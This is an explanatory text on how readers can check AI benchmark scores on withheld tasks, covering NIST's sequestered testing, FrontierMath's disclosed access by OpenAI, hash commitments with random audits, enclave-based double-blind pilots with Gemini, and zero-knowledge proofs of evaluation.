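In the specimen disclosure, the evaluator reports that model A solved 14 of the 40 withheld tasks. Readers can't rerun those tasks, and the count could be misleading. The evaluator might have swapped some tasks after seeing the results, or graded them wrongly. The developer might have seen the tasks beforehand, or supplied a different model from the one its customers use. Each method for checking such a score deals with some of these problems and requires the reader to trust somebody.

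### Sequestered evaluation

In a *sequestered evaluation*, an independent body keeps the items and runs the models itself. NIST has long tested face recognition software this way. In its Face Recognition Vendor Test, companies submit their algorithms and NIST runs them all on the same private data. Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that NIST often keeps the data secret even after an evaluation ends. NIST publishes detailed results using standard measures, such as how often an algorithm wrongly matches two different people, and reports problems such as demographic bias.

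NIST runs the companies' algorithms itself, so the companies never receive the test. If NIST did its work honestly and competently, readers can conclude that every algorithm was tested on the same items under the same conditions. NIST sells no face recognition software, which is a good reason to trust its impartiality. But outsiders can't check for mislabelled images because they never see the data.

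In July 2026 NIST launched a similar programme for other kinds of AI, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three tests cover quantum dots, genomics data and video events. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. It plans a public leaderboard with each model's name, scores and uncertainty.

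AITE is still very small. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and plans to add very few of either in the first of four phases. NIST also warns against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can stay away. Readers have to trust the data providers as well as NIST, because a provider could leak its own dataset.

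Sequestered evaluation is harder with the strongest language models because their developers rarely let the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave their servers. The evaluator then has to send its test items to the developer, so the items are no longer fully sequestered.

### Private content with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the results into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability.

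Truong and colleagues base their case for private content partly on economics. If developers know exactly what a benchmark rewards, they may work on that instead of on the underlying ability. In one economic model the paper cites, hiding how much each measure counts makes people spread their effort over several measures. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the assumptions, and that openness can work better if developers respond by improving their AI models rather than by gaming the test.

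Truong and colleagues' main precedent is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outside experts also review the test. Universities can therefore judge whether the SAT suits their purpose without seeing its current questions. Truong and colleagues point out that secrecy is harder to maintain when testing AI models, because a developer's servers can store the whole test, while a human candidate remembers only a little of it.

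SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the company Scale AI, uses unpublished tests written by experts and excludes models that may already have seen the prompts. Scale AI explains its general methods, but Truong and colleagues rate the openness of SEAL's design as only low to moderate. The larger concern is that Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers, a conflict of interest that NIST does not have. A client's model could have been trained on tasks similar to those in the test, even if nobody leaked a question.

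A public design helps readers decide whether a test is worth running, but it doesn't show that anyone ran it correctly. Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring formula, which they count as content. This makes verification harder, since readers who don't know the formula can't work out how much the missing items could change the score. Hiding the questions and answers but publishing the formula seems a better compromise, because the formula is much less useful to a developer that doesn't have the questions.

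### Who could see FrontierMath

"Private" items can also be hidden from everyone except one developer. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for it and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, owns the 300 problems it first commissioned. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know an AI company was sponsoring them.

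Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives exact figures for OpenAI's access to the first version of the benchmark. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that Epoch added later.

| | Private problems | OpenAI had the problem and solution | OpenAI had only the problem | OpenAI had neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

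Epoch calls both the 53 and the 20 "held out", but the 20 are better protected. OpenAI could have studied the 53 problems and worked out the answers. Epoch gave OpenAI neither the statements nor the solutions of the other 20. But it has run OpenAI's models on all 48 Tier 4 problems through OpenAI's own service, so the text of those 20 has also passed through OpenAI's servers. Epoch described OpenAI's promise not to train on the material as a verbal agreement, in a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

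The held-out problems let Epoch check whether access helped:

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Problems with solutions at OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Contamination could explain the gap in Tiers 1–3, but the gap in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction. Epoch reports that neither gap is statistically significant. Because the held-out sets are small, this is only limited evidence against contamination. The gap in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so Epoch would usually fail to detect contamination that raised the score by 10 points.

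A near-perfect score is easier to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4. By then Epoch had released a second version with 41 private Tier 4 problems, so if the score covers all 41, Astra failed only one. Epoch had removed seven Tier 4 problems from the first version. Even if all seven were among the 20 that it held out, 13 of those would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12. If Epoch has not given OpenAI any more of the problems, access to the solutions can't explain the result.

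### Commitments and audit sampling

The FrontierMath figures depend on Epoch's account of which problems it held out and what it ran. Cryptography can let outsiders check part of such an account. The evaluator puts a secret file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and publishes that string as a *commitment* to the file. Changing even one letter of the file gives a different string.

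*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines two properties a commitment needs: it must be *hiding*, meaning the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and *binding*, meaning nobody can later produce a different file with the same fingerprint. The evaluator makes the fingerprint hiding by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it. Without that string, someone who guessed the question could confirm it by hashing the guess.

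For a suite with 40 withheld tasks, an audit could work like this:

1. The evaluator makes a separate fingerprint for each task, covering the prompt, the reference answer and the grading code.
2. Before running any model, it publishes the 40 fingerprints in a dated register that it can't edit.
3. It runs the test and publishes fingerprints of the transcripts and grades.
4. A public random draw selects ten tasks.
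5. The evaluator gives an auditor the files, random strings and transcripts for those ten tasks. The auditor recomputes the fingerprints, checks that each transcript contains the committed task, and grades the answers again.

The fingerprints of the transcripts are needed because the evaluator could otherwise run easier tasks and then show the auditor the original files.

Suppose the evaluator altered eight of the 40 tasks. The chance that all ten opened tasks are unaltered is 32/40 × 31/39 × … × 23/31, or about 8%, so the auditor has a 92% chance of finding at least one alteration. Smaller changes are easier to hide, but they also have less effect on the score of the 200-task suite:

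| Tasks altered | Largest effect on the full-suite score | Chance that opening ten tasks finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 25% |
| 2 | 1 point | 44% |
| 4 | 2 points | 70% |
| 8 | 4 points | 92% |

An audit of this size therefore protects well against a badly wrong score, but not against a small change that decides a close comparison. Opening 20 tasks would raise the chance of catching at least one of two alterations to 76%, but it would also reveal half of the withheld tasks to the auditor. If those tasks were opened to the public, developers could train on them, and the evaluator would have to replace them. Hazardous tasks need an auditor who is allowed to see them and can keep them secret.

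The evaluator must not choose the sample, since it could avoid the tasks it altered. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a solution to a similar problem. The parties first fix the model, the evaluation rules and the method for turning a public number into a sample. They then wait for a number that none of them controls, such as the result of a named lottery. Anyone can later confirm the sample by repeating the calculation. The order is essential because an evaluator that knew the number in advance could alter only the tasks that would stay closed.

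Election auditors also fix a list of ballots before they draw a public random sample from it, as *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) explains. The paper's survey of earlier work includes TRUCE, which applies the idea to private test data. TRUCE commits to each test item, and the auditor chooses at random which ones to open.

An evaluator could still publish several sets of fingerprints and later point to the one with the most convenient results. A single register that shows every set would expose this. The auditor should also treat a refusal to open a selected task as a failed check, because otherwise the evaluator could refuse whenever an altered task was drawn.

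Security researchers face a related problem because they have to keep software vulnerabilities secret until somebody fixes them. Anthropic publishes a ledger of commitments, or fingerprints, for vulnerabilities that its models have found and that it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details of one, anyone can compare them with the earlier fingerprint. Nobody can tell from the ledger whether a finding that is still secret is a real vulnerability. Checking the findings also takes time, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates Anthropic lists. Most reported vulnerabilities can eventually become public, but some benchmark items never should, so a benchmark also needs a private audit.

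If the ten opened tasks pass, readers have good evidence that the evaluator didn't change many tasks after publishing the fingerprints. They still have to trust the auditor, and to trust that the transcripts are genuine unless the auditor reruns the model. The check doesn't rule out that the developer saw the tasks.

A developer can also commit to its model, so that it can't pass the test with one model and sell another. The order matters here too, because a company that sees the audit data before it commits could tune its model to that data first. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification process that uses this order.

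### Secure enclaves and the double-blind pilots

A commitment keeps the tasks fixed, but it doesn't hide them from a developer whose servers run the model. A *secure enclave* is meant to hide them. It is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. The manufacturer also puts a secret key in the chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software that is running. Users can check this signed statement, called an *attestation*, before they send anything to the enclave.

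In August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced two tests of a Google model inside an enclave. They call the tests double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. Six parties contributed:

| Party | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
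| Google Cloud | The enclave, with one NVIDIA H100 processor |
| OpenMined, a non-profit | PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides |
| MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation | Unused prompts from its safety benchmark, AILuminate |
| AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI | Encrypted the MLCommons prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own private prompts for a second test, on harmful content in Singapore's context |

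The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, so they couldn't have leaked through earlier tests. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime.

The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), *Double Blind Evals*, sets out seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and its evaluation code, and both sides confirm that they want to go ahead.
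2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side obtains the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or benchmark to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its private files and code, and can black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews the visible code from the other and approves it.
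7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed.

The blacked-out code in step 5 could copy the prompts and send them out of the enclave. PySyft addresses this with a list of permitted operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere. A separate tool checks that the hidden code uses only operations on the list. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading it.

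The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Gemini depends on Google's proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and the list didn't cover all of it. AVERI accepted this knowingly. Trask and colleagues report two further weaknesses. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its public source code, so they can't confirm for themselves that the two match. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation.

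These weaknesses matter more because of Google's other roles. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them. This assumption is reasonable when the cloud provider has no stake in the test. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the code that nobody else inspected and helped to verify the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google considerably more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in the technical report might suggest.

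The arrangement still makes the prompts much less likely to end up in the developer's training data by accident. A stronger demonstration would use a cloud provider unconnected to the model's owner and code that the evaluator can fully check.

Trask and colleagues report that the process worked from start to finish, but they publish no benchmark scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. They put the computing overhead at under 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. They still have to extend the method to the largest models, which need many processors working together.

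The enclave's signed fingerprint covers its software but not the model weights, which are loaded separately. An evaluator therefore also needs some assurance that these are the weights customers use. One possible check is to ask the enclave's copy and the public service the same harmless questions and compare the answers.

In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and what was then called the UK AI Safety Institute used PySyft to run GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The model and data were both public, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so the trial protected no secrets, but it helped the developers identify missing security features. Enclaves are also coming into use in medicine. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes a service that tests medical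 models on patient data without exposing the models or the data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets outsiders verify a score mathematically, without trusting hardware. The developer commits to its model and the evaluator commits to the items. Whoever runs the test also produces the proof, a file showing that the committed model gets a particular score on the committed items under a stated grading rule. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the items. *VeriLoRA* (2025) calls this *verifiable testing* and distinguishes it from *verifiable inference*, which proves that a model produced one particular output.

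Such a proof would rule out a false score, as long as the cryptography is sound. But whoever computes the proof usually needs both the model and the items in readable form, so they stay secret from readers but not from that party. Two organisations that don't trust each other would still need an enclave or another way of computing jointly.

The main obstacle is the cost of producing the proof. These are published times for three set-ups, with models far smaller than today's strongest:

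| Proof system | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds for one pass through the model |
| ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B | About 2,646 seconds per token |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the first of these times, and *DiFR* (2025) reports the other two. A model normally makes one pass for each token of its answer. At 803 seconds a pass, *DiFR* puts the proving time for a 2,000-token answer at about 18 days. Proving forty such answers one after another, one for each withheld task, would take about two years. This estimate may be too high, because a prover could in principle check a finished answer in one longer pass. It could also be too low, because agents often produce much more than 2,000 tokens on a task.

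Checking a proof takes far less time than producing it. The proof that took 388 seconds to produce takes about 2.4 seconds to verify. *NanoZK* (2026) projects that verification would take about 30 seconds on 12 processor threads for a model with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

Proof systems also replace some of a model's calculations with approximations, so the proof may apply to a slightly different model from the one on sale. In *NanoZK*'s tests on three small models, approximations based on lookup tables made no measurable difference to how well the models predicted text. A cruder method more than doubled their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports that a range of models were about as accurate as their standard versions. A developer that publishes a proof should include a similar comparison for its own model.

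Checks that need less computation reveal more and provide less certainty. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a particular path. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but the verifier sees some of the model's weights and checks only part of the calculation.

A proof of the model's calculations also isn't enough to verify the score on many benchmarks. An agent's score depends on the files, tools and tests around the model, so the proof would have to cover those too. If people grade the answers, the proof can show that the evaluator added up the grades correctly, but not that the graders did their job well. For a suite with 40 withheld tasks, commitments and a random audit are currently much more practical.

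### Faulty items and unequal difficulty

A score can pass all of these checks even if the test is faulty. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in the first. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Even if Epoch had committed to the first version and published a valid zero-knowledge proof for every score, the scores would still have been based on faulty problems. Almost all the problems were private, so few people could notice the errors.

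Finding such faults requires someone who understands the subject and can read the items, so the auditing team should include a subject expert, who can also check the audit sample for faults. If 17 of the 40 withheld tasks were faulty, about the same share as in FrontierMath, ten tasks drawn at random would contain about four faulty ones. An auditor who only compared fingerprints would pass them, but a biologist or mathematician reading the same files might well find the faults.

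Reading ten tasks is a poor way to judge whether the withheld part is as difficult as the released part, because experts' difficulty ratings may poorly predict which tasks models fail. Even if an auditor confirms that model A solved 60% of the released tasks and 35% of the withheld ones, the evaluator must still compare that gap with other models' gaps, as described earlier, to learn what caused it.
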